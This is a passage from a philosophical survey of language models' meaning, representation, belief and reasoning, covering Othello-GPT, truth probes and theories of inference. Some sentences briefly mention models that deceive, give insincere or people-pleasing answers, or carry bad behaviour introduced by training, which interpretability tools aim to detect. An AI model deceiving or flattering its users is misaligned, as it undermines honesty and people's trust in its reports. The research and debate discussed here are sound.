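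The view has more trouble with new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about Marion Starlight, who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the reaction that followed the Terror. "Marion Starlight" seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him before, so the model can't have borrowed the reference. They considered four groups of people whose attitudes might supply it:

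- The people who gave feedback during training. But models without such training could probably do the task too.
- The developers. But suppose one team builds a model as a chatbot and another builds the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first team's model could coin names that refer.
- The user who wrote the prompt. But a random process might have produced the same prompt.
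- The reader. But then marks that the wind makes in sand could mean something too.

If language models have intentions, as an interpretationist might say, the problem disappears. Pepp suggests something weaker, a basic ability to have a particular object in mind. But borrowed words might explain more than Lederman and Mahowald allow. Suppose a simple program prints "Let's call the largest planet Zorb. Zorb has a red spot." "Zorb" seems to refer to Jupiter because of what "the largest planet" already means, and nobody would credit the program with having Jupiter in mind. The description of Starlight is long enough to identify Robespierre in a similar way.

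### Whether the words need intentions behind them

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models' outputs have even borrowed meaning. They argue that an output has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it had suitable intentions, and that language models have none, so their outputs are meaningless.

For the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to mean that. Most of us would still judge that she said something false. Her intention seems to have fixed what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently. More generally, any string of letters could mean anything in some possible language, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a speaker needs at least implicit beliefs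 and intentions to be using the conventions of English rather than those of another language.

The example shows that intentions can select one of the meanings a word already has, but not that a word has no meaning unless its producer selects one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a case in which Sita overhears the sentence and repeats that someone said a bat is stuck in the window, without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant. They accept that her report takes its content from the first speaker, and that a photocopy of *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the copier has no intentions. So the intentions can belong to someone earlier in the chain, and many people with intentions wrote the text a model is trained on.

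They reply that a copier preserves the meaning of the original, whereas a language model responds only to statistical patterns that happen to accompany meaning. If you ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly, they say there is no fact about whether "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment. This is hard to believe, since the model gave that answer because people had written about the animal, and would not have given it if every "bat" in its training text had been a cricket bat.

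Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several arguments for the second premise. Many tokens are fragments that mean nothing by themselves, and "bat" gets the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the writer meant. The same type of network can also process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in it identifies its input as language. Developers train models to predict tokens, so they think any intentions a model might have are only about tokens.

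The point about "bat" is true only of the numbers the network starts with. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that older systems kept one fixed list of numbers for both senses of "bank". But by the later layers of a transformer, "bat" has different activations in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. This matters because Hattiangadi and Schoubye set a fairly low standard for an implicit intention. Sita has one if her concept of the animal, rather than her concept of the sports equipment, leads her to say "bat". A model could have something similar if the right activations cause its output. We don't expect a brain cell to carry a label either, showing whether its signals come from the eyes or the ears.

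Those activations may still not be a concept of an animal, since they might only register that the word occurred near "cave". The second premise therefore depends on whether a model's internal states can be about bats, and pointing out that the model handles tokens doesn't settle the question.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that even if a model's outputs are meaningless, we can learn from them by pretending that a competent speaker produced them, much as Mallory suggests. But meaningless text can't be false. Baggio and Murphy, though sceptical about reference themselves, worry that a model's biography of Peano would then contain errors only under some reader's interpretation, which is a strange thing to say if the model gets a date wrong.

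### How an internal state could be mistaken

A state can carry information about something without being about it. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't misrepresent it. A belief that there is a bat in the window is about bats only if the belief could be wrong.

A frog shows why this is difficult to explain. Flies usually cause the state in its brain that makes it shoot out its tongue, but bees sometimes cause it too. If a state is about whatever causes it, this one is about flies or bees, so a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake. The same would be true if a speck of dirt caused the state.

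Many philosophers solve this by appealing to the frog's evolutionary history. Earlier frogs with this state survived because it led them to eat flies, not because it made them snap at dirt. The state therefore has the function of detecting flies, just as the heart has the function of pumping blood and not of making a thumping noise. When dirt sets the state off, it fails to do what evolution selected it to do, so it is wrong by a standard that doesn't depend on anyone interpreting the frog.

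Training also selects, because it preserves internal states that improve the model's performance. But in pretraining, performing well means only predicting text accurately. If a passage continues with "the Earth is flat", the model does well to predict those words. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore focus on a later stage, in which people rank a model's answers, partly by whether they are true. Developers use the rankings to train a second network to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the model to produce answers that this network scores highly. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's later summary of the argument, internal states that help the model give true answers persist because they carry information about the world, and so they acquire the function of tracking it. When one of these states leads the model to say, falsely, that Peano taught in Bologna, it misrepresents the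 world.

The information reaches the model only through human writing, but most people who can think about enriched uranium have never been near any. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a model doesn't need senses or a body for its states to be about the world, and that having them wouldn't be enough. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would have far richer data than a language model, but it would still only be predicting recordings. This partly supports Searle's answer to the robot reply, since adding a camera isn't enough. The robot needs a history in which its states survived because they helped it deal with the things in front of the camera. Some recent robots have such a history, because their developers train vision, language and movement together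 on how well the robot's actions turn out.

Grindrod finds it odd that feedback, such a small part of training, could determine whether a model has content, when models were already impressive without it. Theories of selected function have a similar consequence for animals, though. The first frog with a fly detector got it from a mutation, and on these theories the detector had no function until selection had favored it. Feedback has also become a much larger part of training since 2023. Grindrod still thinks a model can use words meaningfully, because the language already exists. He takes theories of how words get their meaning to be a better guide to a model's outputs than theories of how mental states get theirs. He could well be right about the words, but the model would then produce meaningful sentences without having any thoughts behind them.

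A more serious objection is that people reward answers they think are true. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that feedback therefore directs a model's states towards human beliefs rather than the world. Suppose everyone ranking the answers wrongly believes that you can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. A model that agrees with them will score better than one that doesn't, so training will favour states that track their beliefs.

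Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the frog's history is also less precise than it looks, since it doesn't obviously favour "fly" over "food" or "small dark moving thing". But raters' mistakes do affect which states survive, so the objection seems fair for training that relies on opinion. It has less force where nobody's opinion decides the result, as when developers reward a model because its program passes a set of tests or a computer verifies its proof. A state that tracks popular mistakes about programming will then do badly. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that even pretraining may be enough in a narrow field like a board game, where the easiest way to predict the next move may be to keep track of the pieces. Researchers can test whether a particular model does this by reading and changing its activations.

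If models have states with content, the content may not match any human concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a model's training and standards of success are very unlike ours, so it may group things in ways we never would. A state that helps it answer questions about bats might cover more than bats, or only some of them. We could still say that the model believes there is a bat in the window, but that might be only a rough translation, as it is when we say that a frog believes there is a fly.

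## What can be inferred from a model's inner workings

What a model's states do inside the network partly determines whether they are about bats, flies or anything else. Many people think there is no need to look inside, because they believe a language model only predicts the next word and therefore doesn't think.

### The argument from word prediction

Cappelen and Dever call this argument the "just an X" fallacy. Their examples include a remark by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that language models are little more than "autocomplete on steroids". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. Similarly, a model that predicts tokens might also do other things, possibly by predicting tokens.

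A more careful sceptic adds the premise that token prediction fully explains everything the system does. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody has shown this or knows how to, for language models or for brains. They also ask whether "everything the system does" includes understanding questions. If it does, the sceptic has conceded that the model understands, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion. The sceptic seems able to avoid this dilemma by describing the evidence neutrally, as the production of certain strings of text, and arguing that once we have explained the strings we have no reason to believe in any understanding.

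But token prediction doesn't explain the strings a model produces very well, because it describes the model's task and not its method. Given the text "6,317 + 2,845 =", a good model assigns a high probability to 9,162. It may have stored that sum during training, or some part of the network may add the numbers. "It predicts the next token" is equally true in both cases.

Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer a limit on the trained model from its pretraining objective. The inference ignores later training, which has other objectives, and treats what developers rewarded as a complete account of what they got. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make a similar point about evolution. Natural selection favours whatever helps organisms reproduce, yet it produced people who get many things right about the world. Goldstein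 and Levinstein add that a network that must predict the words of a physics textbook would benefit from representing some physics.

These replies show that a token predictor could think, but not that any existing one does. Training for prediction can also reward shortcuts, and the sceptic can still say that actual models rely on them. Some limits follow from a network's design before any training, as Millière and Buckner accept. A transformer provably can't solve certain problems unless people change its design or how they run it. The claim about shortcuts concerns what happens inside a trained network, so researchers can test it.

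### Three tests for a representation

Engineers often use "representation" for any pattern of activations that correlates with some feature of the input. Philosophers usually require more. In Millière and Buckner's account, the pattern must carry information about the feature, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the feature.

In a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are", because the subject is "keys". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is". Modern models generally get such sentences right, and one hypothesis to explain this is that some pattern of activations represents the subject as plural.

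To look for the information, researchers train a probe. They run many sentences through the model, record the activations x at one layer, and label each recording "singular" or "plural". A simple probe then learns a list of weights w and a number b, and computes

score = w · x + b

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the subject as plural if the total is positive. It never receives the sentence. If it also classifies the subjects of new sentences correctly, the activations contain information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

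The model might still not use that information. Researchers test this by erasing or reversing it while leaving the other activations as intact as they can. If the model then continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is", it was relying on the information they changed. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which erasing information about grammatical number damaged the model's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects.

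The last test uses mistakes the model makes without interference, such as writing "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". If the model made the mistake because it misrepresented the subject, the probe should classify the subject as singular, and pushing the activations towards "plural" should correct the verb. Millière and Buckner point out that this test presupposes some account of what the pattern is supposed to track, such as its selected function. Without one, a researcher can show that the pattern helped cause the wrong verb, but not that the pattern itself was an error.

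Even if all this succeeded, it might not persuade a sceptic, since grammar is a fact about words and a word predictor might be expected to learn it. It would be a stronger result if a network trained only on symbols came to represent the thing those symbols describe.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known result of that kind comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3" from 20 million random games. It received no rules, and nothing in its input indicated that there was a board or that B4 is next to C4.

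After training, the model's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorizing games can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, a quarter of the tree of possible games, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong about a quarter of the time on an untrained copy of the network, whose activations preserve some information about the moves. This is evidence against a possibility that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, in which the activations store only the list of moves and the probe learns to apply the rules of Othello to compute the board.

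For the intervention, they chose a board B′ that differed from the real one by a single disc, for example with E6 black instead of white. Let L measure how far the probe's reading is from B′. They adjusted the activations in small steps that reduce L:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here α sets the size of the step. Training adjusts the weights in much the same way, but this edit changes only the activations. Li and colleagues had to repeat the edit at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise use information about the original board. The model's predictions then changed to moves that would be legal on the edited board. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, this worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

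Researchers can easily look for the wrong thing in a network. The 1.7% error rate came from fairly complex probes, while simple ones of the w · x + b kind were wrong more than 20% of the time. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that simple probes could read the board from the same network if the labels marked each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, take this as a warning against projecting our own concepts onto a network. The warning is a good one, though the network's way of sorting the discs makes sense, since which moves are legal depends on whose turn it is.

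Later work is evidence against the idea that the network learned the few general rules found in the game's instructions. It seems to compute the state of the board using what Millière and Buckner call a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict but together usually give the right answer. One such rule might cover only what happens to a single square when someone plays beside it. The earlier result still holds, because the network has an internal board and uses it. Millière and Buckner add that there is no evidence that it plays out sequences of moves in advance. Its training did little to encourage this, since the games were random and winning wasn't rewarded.

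The basic finding extends beyond one small network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello test with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found the board layout in all of them, with accuracy of up to 99%. The models had also learned very similar features of the board.

### Inside larger models

Othello is a closed world with exact rules, which Goldstein and Levinstein compare to a grammar because they make some moves well formed and others not. They therefore also consider models trained on ordinary text. In one study, probes on Llama-2's activations recovered roughly where places are and when events happened, although the model had learned about them only from text.

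In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced chains of representations in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the model with simplified parts that have nearly the same inputs and outputs but far fewer units active at once, and traced how these units, called features, led to one another. Goldstein and Levinstein report three findings from this work. When the model wrote a rhyming poem, features for possible rhyme words became active before it began the line that would end with one of them. To answer some factual questions, the model combined facts that it stored separately. Many of the same features were active for a concept in English, French and Chinese, and separate parts of the model handled the final step of putting it into each language.

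In the poem, a word the model had not yet produced was already affecting the words before it. This counts against the argument from word prediction, in which people often infer that a model can't be working towards anything further ahead because it produces one token at a time. The evidence is less direct than in Othello-GPT, because it depends on how faithfully the simplified parts copy the originals.

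A newer technique, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to take a network's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. Goldstein and Levinstein report that such oracles can answer kinds of question they weren't trained on, and have detected bad behaviour that further training had introduced into a model. That makes them useful for finding things nobody thought to look for. But an oracle is itself a capable language model, so its answers may come from its own abilities rather than from what the network represents. That suspicion is harder to dismiss than it was for a simple probe, and researchers would still need to intervene on the network to check the oracle's answers.

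### Looking for beliefs

A model can represent the claim that Paris is in Italy without taking it to be true. To find a model's beliefs, Herrmann and Levinstein want researchers to look for an internal mark that distinguishes sentences the model treats as true from those it treats as false, and that helps determine its output. They look inside the model partly because the usual ways of finding out what people believe fail. You can learn whether someone thinks rain is more likely than snow by letting them choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A language model can't collect the dollar, and it isn't clear that it would care about money if it could. Herrmann and Levinstein also said in 2024 that models do little besides produce text, which is much less true of today's coding agents.

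They propose four criteria, all of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | Requirement | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The marks are mostly correct on matters the model should know about | Try well-known facts about capital cities |
| Coherence | The marks fit together logically and survive rewording | Compare "the cup is to the right of the dog" with "the dog is to the left of the cup" |
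| Uniformity | One way of reading the marks works across subjects | Train a probe on cities and try it on numbers |
| Use | The model relies on the marks to produce its output | Reverse the mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and see whether the model stops recommending an umbrella |

Accuracy is included because true beliefs should help explain why models do so well. Without coherence, we couldn't say what the model believed. Uniformity matters mainly because we want to read a model's beliefs on questions whose answers we don't already know. Use reflects the ordinary idea that beliefs guide what one does.

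No single criterion is enough. Researchers can check accuracy only on settled facts, where "true" coincides with "believed by most Westerners" and "easy to verify online". They can check coherence without knowing the answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way must be either even or odd, though nobody knows which. But many properties besides truth are coherent in this way.

An early failure shows that a probe may be detecting something other than truth. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that seemed to detect truth very well. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the test sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but nothing like "Paris is not the capital of France". On one set of common facts, adding negated sentences cut the probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, where guessing would score about 50%. This happened even when the probes had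 trained on some other negated sentences. Millière and Buckner suggest that the probes had learned something like "is a simple, positive sentence found on Wikipedia".

Later research has made progress on this. Friedman and Duede report that Marks and Tegmark found a clear separation between true and false statements in sufficiently large models, and could change whether a model treated a statement as true by editing its activations. Bürger and colleagues found two relevant directions in the activations, a general truth direction, g, and another, p, whose effect depends on whether the sentence is negated. A simplified calculation shows how this could produce the earlier failure. Suppose that true statements differ from false ones by g + p when they are affirmative and by g − p when they contain "not". A probe trained on affirmative sentences will measure along g + p. On negated sentences,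 the difference it registers between true and false is

(g + p) · (g − p) = |g|² − |p|²

If g and p are equally long, this is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If p is longer, the result is negative and the probe tends to classify true statements as false. A probe that measures along g alone will work on both kinds of sentence if g and p are at right angles.

Friedman and Duede think a model that had a whole direction for truth but used it only in some cases would differ significantly from human minds. That may be so, but Block's Martians could have beliefs despite a psychology very different from ours. A two-part system could also meet the uniformity requirement if researchers knew how to read it, and Herrmann and Levinstein expect the requirement to become easier to meet as methods improve.

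The criterion of use is harder to apply to beliefs than to grammar. When a sentence has a plural subject, everyone knows which verb form the model should write. But accurate beliefs help both a system that tells the truth and one that deceives, and the two will write different things. To predict how editing a belief should change what a system writes, researchers need to know the system's goal. Friedman and Duede report that there is no consensus on whether current models have beliefs.

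### Whether looking inside can settle anything

Goldstein and Levinstein, who find the evidence about beliefs inconclusive, are much more confident about representation. They take five conditions from leading philosophical theories and argue that language models meet each of them:

- The system's states carry information about the world, as probes indicate.
- Those states affect what the system does, as interventions indicate.
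- The states work together somewhat as they do in ordinary reasoning. When GPT-4 judged whether something counted as a mop, it weighed the object's shape, its use and its maker's purpose much as people do.
- Relations among the states mirror relations among things. GPT-3 could learn how some shades of red match numerical colour codes and then work out the codes for blues.
- Something like natural selection shaped the states, in this case training.

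This is a strong case that such systems can have representations, whichever of these theories is right. But the evidence comes from several different networks, and the results about mops and colours come from models' answers, not from their activations. Goldstein and Levinstein also allow that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions to some degree, though they think language models meet them to a higher degree.

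Cappelen and Dever agree that models think, but they deny that this research can show it. In their example, researchers work out which image most strongly activates part of a vision network. If the image looks like a dog's snout, the researchers may conclude that this part detects snouts. But the image is only an arrangement of pixels, and the researchers themselves labelled it a snout. If a pattern of neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, that wouldn't mean you were representing Argentina.

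This is a fair objection to labelling parts of a network by what they resemble. It is weaker against the Othello experiments, where changing the internal state for one disc changed the moves that depended on that disc. Something still has to make the state about a disc, as Millière and Buckner would agree, and probing does not provide a theory of content. But Cappelen and Dever accept that such results might support conclusions about thought if combined with further philosophical argument. Nearly all evidence about minds, including the conversations they prefer to start from, needs a premise linking it to the conclusion.

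Cappelen and Dever also argue that failing to find the right mechanism wouldn't show that a system isn't reasoning. A speaker's brain might contain a complete set of grammatical rules but normally produce speech using rough shortcuts, which it checks against the rules and corrects in quiet moments. A scientist who studied the brain only during speech would find the shortcuts and miss the rules, but they think the speaker would still be following the rules, even if the rules were outside the speaker's head, for example with a linguist who corrects mistakes. By the same reasoning, Othello-GPT might be following the rules of Othello, because training on legal games corrected its local rules. That seems right if following the rules means conforming to them for the right historical reason. But it doesn't help explain how the network handles a new position, because the local rules explain that.

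Friedman and Duede think research on internal states needs to start from behaviour. They distinguish believing something from accepting it. A lawyer may accept, for the purposes of a trial, that a client is innocent without believing it. The acceptance guides what the lawyer says and has to fit with the rest of the case, so a similar state in a model could pass many of the tests for belief. Acceptance varies with the practical stakes, whereas belief responds to evidence and shouldn't change just because the stakes do. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to vary both the evidence and the stakes and see what the model does, and current probes can't do this.

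The rhyming poem raises a similar problem about intentions. The model seemed to have a plan because it had a rhyme word ready, but alternative rhymes also influenced how it wrote the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams took this as a sign that the model isn't committed to a word the way someone with an intention is committed to an outcome. Friedman and Duede reply that people often choose a plan partly because it leaves a good fallback open. The same internal evidence fits both views, so a better test would be to see how the model behaves when its first choice becomes unavailable.

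Friedman and Duede borrow an example from neuroscience about fish that navigate with weak electric fields. Scientists had mapped how these fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They learned only by watching the fish hunt that such signals are mostly communication and that prey produce much narrower ones. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the prompts, the available tools, the earlier conversation and the training. They think we could answer many practical questions about models this way without deciding whether models have mental states.

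The example supports using behaviour to guide the search, but the scientists still had to look inside the fish to find the filter. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues for using both methods. Different algorithms can produce the same behaviour, which is a reason to look inside a model, but its behaviour in unusual cases and its patterns of failure suggest which algorithm to look for. The paper also questions whether a network has one correct division into parts. The number of features that one popular method finds depends on settings the experimenter chooses, and this may be no more worrying than biologists studying both cells and organs. If so, a state that counts as a belief in one useful description of a network may not appear in another.

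The two methods together could help explain why the model reverses its answer about two medicines when you reword the question. Goldstein and Levinstein left open whether it has no stable belief or is only trying to please. If a truth probe gave the same reading under both wordings, and editing that reading changed which medicines the model chose for a treatment plan, we would have good evidence that the model had a belief and that one of its answers was insincere. If the reading changed with the wording, the model would have no stable belief. The test would need a truth probe that works on subjects it wasn't trained on, and researchers still disagree about whether they have one.

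## What makes a process reasoning

Reasoning is a matter of how a system gets from one state to another, so finding out what a model believes would not show whether it reasons. Suppose you remember that it rained last night, and you know that if it rained last night, the streets are wet. You conclude that the streets are wet. Logicians call this pattern modus ponens: from p, and if p then q, infer q. Philosophers disagree about what has to happen in you for this to count as reasoning. A language model that prints the same premises and conclusion may be reasoning by some of their definitions but not by others.

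### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian (2012) gives the most demanding definition in *What is inference?* He points out that one belief can cause another without the person inferring the second from the first. In an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, you see Aline and believe that you see her, which makes you drop your coffee. The coffee stains your shirt, and you come to believe that your shirt is stained. You didn't infer the stain from Aline's presence. Inference can be missing even when one thought leads directly to another. A depressed person's thought "I am having so much fun" might always lead straight to "Yet there is so much suffering in the world", though the person doesn't infer one from the other.

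Boghossian thinks the missing element is that the person takes the first thought to support the second. On his Taking Condition, you infer something only if you take your premises to support it and draw the conclusion for that reason. This would explain why a mathematician is upset to learn that a conclusion is only probable given the premises, while a scientist may not be, since the two took their premises to provide different kinds of support. It would also explain why ordinary people can't infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from them, but hardly anyone could see that without the proof. By the same standard, a model that produced a true theorem without any intermediate steps would not have inferred it.

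Boghossian describes reasoning that a person does consciously and voluntarily. He allows that a less demanding account may be right for the fast, automatic reasoning below that level. So anyone who cites him to show that language models don't reason at all is claiming more than he does.

### Carroll's tortoise

It is hard to say what "taking" is. If it means believing that your premises justify your conclusion, many children can't do it. Boghossian imagines Luke, who is playing hide-and-seek and sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree. Luke thinks that Drew wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind the tree, so he must be behind the hedge. Luke seems to be reasoning, though he may not know what a premise is.

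Perhaps Luke needs only a belief that links his premises to his conclusion. Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 why this belief can't be one more premise. In his story, Achilles tries to get a tortoise to accept the conclusion of a simple argument. With the rain example, it would go like this:

1. It rained last night.
2. If it rained last night, the streets are wet.
3. If 1 and 2 are true, the streets are wet.
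4. If 1, 2 and 3 are true, the streets are wet.

The tortoise accepts 1 and 2 but won't conclude that the streets are wet. Achilles persuades it to accept 3 as well, and it still won't conclude anything, so he adds 4. He can go on forever, because each new line only gives the tortoise another premise. To reach any conclusion, a reasoner has to infer it from the premises without first adding a premise that licenses the inference.

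Boghossian therefore considers whether inferring is following a rule, such as modus ponens, and finds another regress. Suppose your rule is to answer every email immediately. To apply it, you seem to need to think that the rule covers any email, that this is an email, and that you must therefore answer it. That is itself an inference, so if every inference requires following a rule and following a rule requires an inference, you can never start. Treating rule-following as just a disposition to act as the rule requires doesn't help, because our dispositions are finite while modus ponens covers infinitely many cases, and because following the rule is supposed to explain why we have the disposition.

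Boghossian is inclined to treat following a rule as something that can't be analysed further. If so, he adds, reasoning may be as difficult to fit into a scientific picture of the world as consciousness. It would also be hard to say what evidence would show that a machine reasons, since nobody would know what to look for in its activations. Nobody would know what to look for in neurons either, but Boghossian thinks it is obvious from our own experience that people reason.

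### Rules built into the system

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, deal with the tortoise by making the rule part of the machinery. They define a "bare inferential transition" from one state to another by three conditions:

- Both states are built from parts, as a sentence is built from words.
- The system is so constructed that a state with the first structure produces one with the second, other things being equal. Apart from logical words such as "if" and "not", it doesn't matter what the states are about.
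- No other factor is responsible for the change.

The rule only has to describe how the system moves from state to state when nothing interferes. No part of the system has to read or believe it. The tortoise accepts premises of the form "p" and "if p then q", but is not built to produce "q" from them, and adding more premises could not fix that.

They contrast inference, which responds to evidence, with association, which doesn't. A strange psychology experiment might leave you thinking of the sun exploding whenever you think of the American president. Being told that the two are unrelated wouldn't break the link, which would weaken only if you repeatedly had one thought without the other. But if you learned that bananas are really red, and that you had been the victim of an elaborate prank, you would stop inferring that something is yellow from its being a banana. A person could get from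 the thought of rain to the thought of wet streets by association or by inference. A machine could also have a fixed rule that leads from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet", but it wouldn't be a logical rule, because it would work only for rain.

There is some evidence that people follow logical rules unconsciously. In an experiment Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe, people read a statement of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds. The experimenters then flashed p for a twentieth of a second, hidden between other images so that nobody consciously saw it. This made people quicker to process q. Flashing q did not make them quicker to process p, although it should have if they had simply associated the two.

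Boghossian could reply that this is something that happens in people rather than something they do. But it casts doubt on the idea that conscious reasoning is the standard case. Siegel argues in *Inference without Reckoning* that people regularly draw inferences without representing what they are responding to or why. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that having the rule built in may be an implicit way of taking the premises to support the conclusion. Melis (2026) also outlines an unreflective kind of taking in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, which compares human and animal inference. If either suggestion is right, a system could meet a version of Boghossian's condition without being able to think about its own reasoning.

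### Wider definitions

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's definition still requires sentence-like states. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, draws a distinction that doesn't. A step is content-specific if it is reliable only because of what its particular inputs and outputs are about. A network that labels photographs has learned to map some pixel patterns to "train" and others to "cherry", and knowing how it does the first tells you little about how to do the second. A step is non-content-specific if the same procedure is right whatever the subject. Shea's example is "All sparrows fly, Abe is a sparrow, therefore Abe flies". The rain inference also qualifies, provided you would treat premises about bananas the same way. Measuring how similar any two stored memories are qualifies too, and it doesn't require sentence-like states.

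Shea drew the distinction to classify computations, not to define reasoning. Millière and Buckner apply it to reasoning because general procedures seem to explain much of reasoning's flexibility. Using a general procedure isn't enough to define reasoning, since a pocket calculator uses one to add any two numbers. Good thinking also involves more than general procedures. Shea thinks human concepts are powerful because they connect the two kinds of step, so that you can recognise a sparrow by its looks and then apply a general rule to it.

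Buckner had earlier looked for the lowest standard a process could meet and still count as rational inference. Kever reports in *UH Philosopher Recognized for Work on Animals and Rational Thought* that Buckner credits elephants, chimpanzees and ravens with rational decisions. On his account, an animal can reason by comparing its situation with rich memories or mental maps, using rules of thumb that work well in its surroundings. A raven might notice that the roofs look as they did on other wet mornings and choose a perch under the eaves, presumably without ever thinking "if it rained, the streets are wet".

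| Account | What getting to "the streets are wet" requires | What qualifies | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boghossian | Concluding it because you take the premises to support it | A person thinking consciously | Automatic processes in a brain or a computer |
| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum | A built-in rule that responds to the form of the premises | Unconscious human inference, and perhaps a logic program | A raven comparing scenes |
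| Shea's general procedures | A method that would work for any subject | A logic program, or a system that compares any two memories | A learned link between rain and wet streets |
| Buckner | A flexible judgement suited to the circumstances | Ravens and chimpanzees | A memorised response |

All four accounts assume that the system's states are about rain and streets, so someone who thinks a logic program only manipulates meaningless symbols will not count it as reasoning under any of them.

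Laukaityte and Colombo (2025), in *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems*, define inference more loosely than Buckner does. They count any step from some representations to another as inference if we can judge it as more or less rational, given information that matters to the organism. Critics say this confuses inference with association. Laukaityte and Colombo answer that there is no sharp boundary, only a range from mere causation to conscious argument. That is probably true of many cases, but Paul Bello, who commented on their article, doubts that deliberate reasoning belongs on the same scale. It seems to depend on abilities that a creature either has or lacks. A looser definition is also not always easier for machines to meet. Laukaityte and Colombo judge how rational a step is partly by the goals and energy of whatever takes it, a standard that makes sense for a hungry animal but is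 hard to apply to a language model. They say only that certain artificial systems could qualify.

### Rule-following inside a network

Boghossian's condition gives researchers little to look for. But Shea's distinction and the definition from Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum both concern mechanisms, which researchers can test by intervening on a network's activations. Millière and Buckner report two relevant findings.

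Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on short programs that assign values to variables. A simple one might be

a = 7, b = a, c = b

and the network has to give the value of c. Early in training, it relied on shallow shortcuts tied to particular content. Later it developed a mechanism that follows the chain from one link to the next. It used its activations as a kind of memory with addresses, and specialised attention units carried information from one place in the program to another. Where they carried it depended on the structure of the program, and not on which variables or values appeared.

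As Millière and Buckner say, this is a clear case of what Shea calls non-content-specific computation. It also seems to meet the standard they derive from Buckner's work, which requires general procedures that respond to structure rather than memorised responses. It is less certain whether it meets Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's definition. The step from "a is 7" and "b is a" to "b is 7" is logically valid, but Millière and Buckner consider it an open question whether the activations have sentence-like parts, and whether the mechanism works across as wide a range of cases as a built-in rule would. Having learned the rule shouldn't count against the network, because "built in" here only means that the rule correctly describes how the system works. For Boghossian, the experiment shows at most an automatic process of the kind he sets aside.

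The network was small and trained only on this task. Millière and Buckner also cite work by Kim and colleagues on how models trained on ordinary text handle syllogisms, such as "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly". The conclusion is false, but it follows from the premises. Kim and colleagues found a circuit, a part of the network responsible for a particular ability, that handles such arguments whatever their subject. But information about the world stored elsewhere in the model can override this circuit, particularly when the logical answer is hard to believe.

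On Shea's distinction, the model has a general procedure and also content-specific habits that compete with it, which is roughly how Shea describes people. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account is harder to apply. They say that a system can have a rule and still break it when another system interrupts, much as someone with aphasia may know English but be unable to produce a sentence. Stored facts about penguins could be that sort of interruption. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also say that a belief or desire can't block a built-in rule, and "penguins can't fly" looks a lot like a belief. One test would be to ask the model only whether the conclusion follows. When experimenters told people to judge an argument's logic and ignore whether its conclusion was believable, an unbelievable conclusion hardly affected their speed or accuracy. If the circuit can likewise determine the model's answer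 when the task calls for logic, the override looks more like interference with an ability the model has.

### What writing out the steps does

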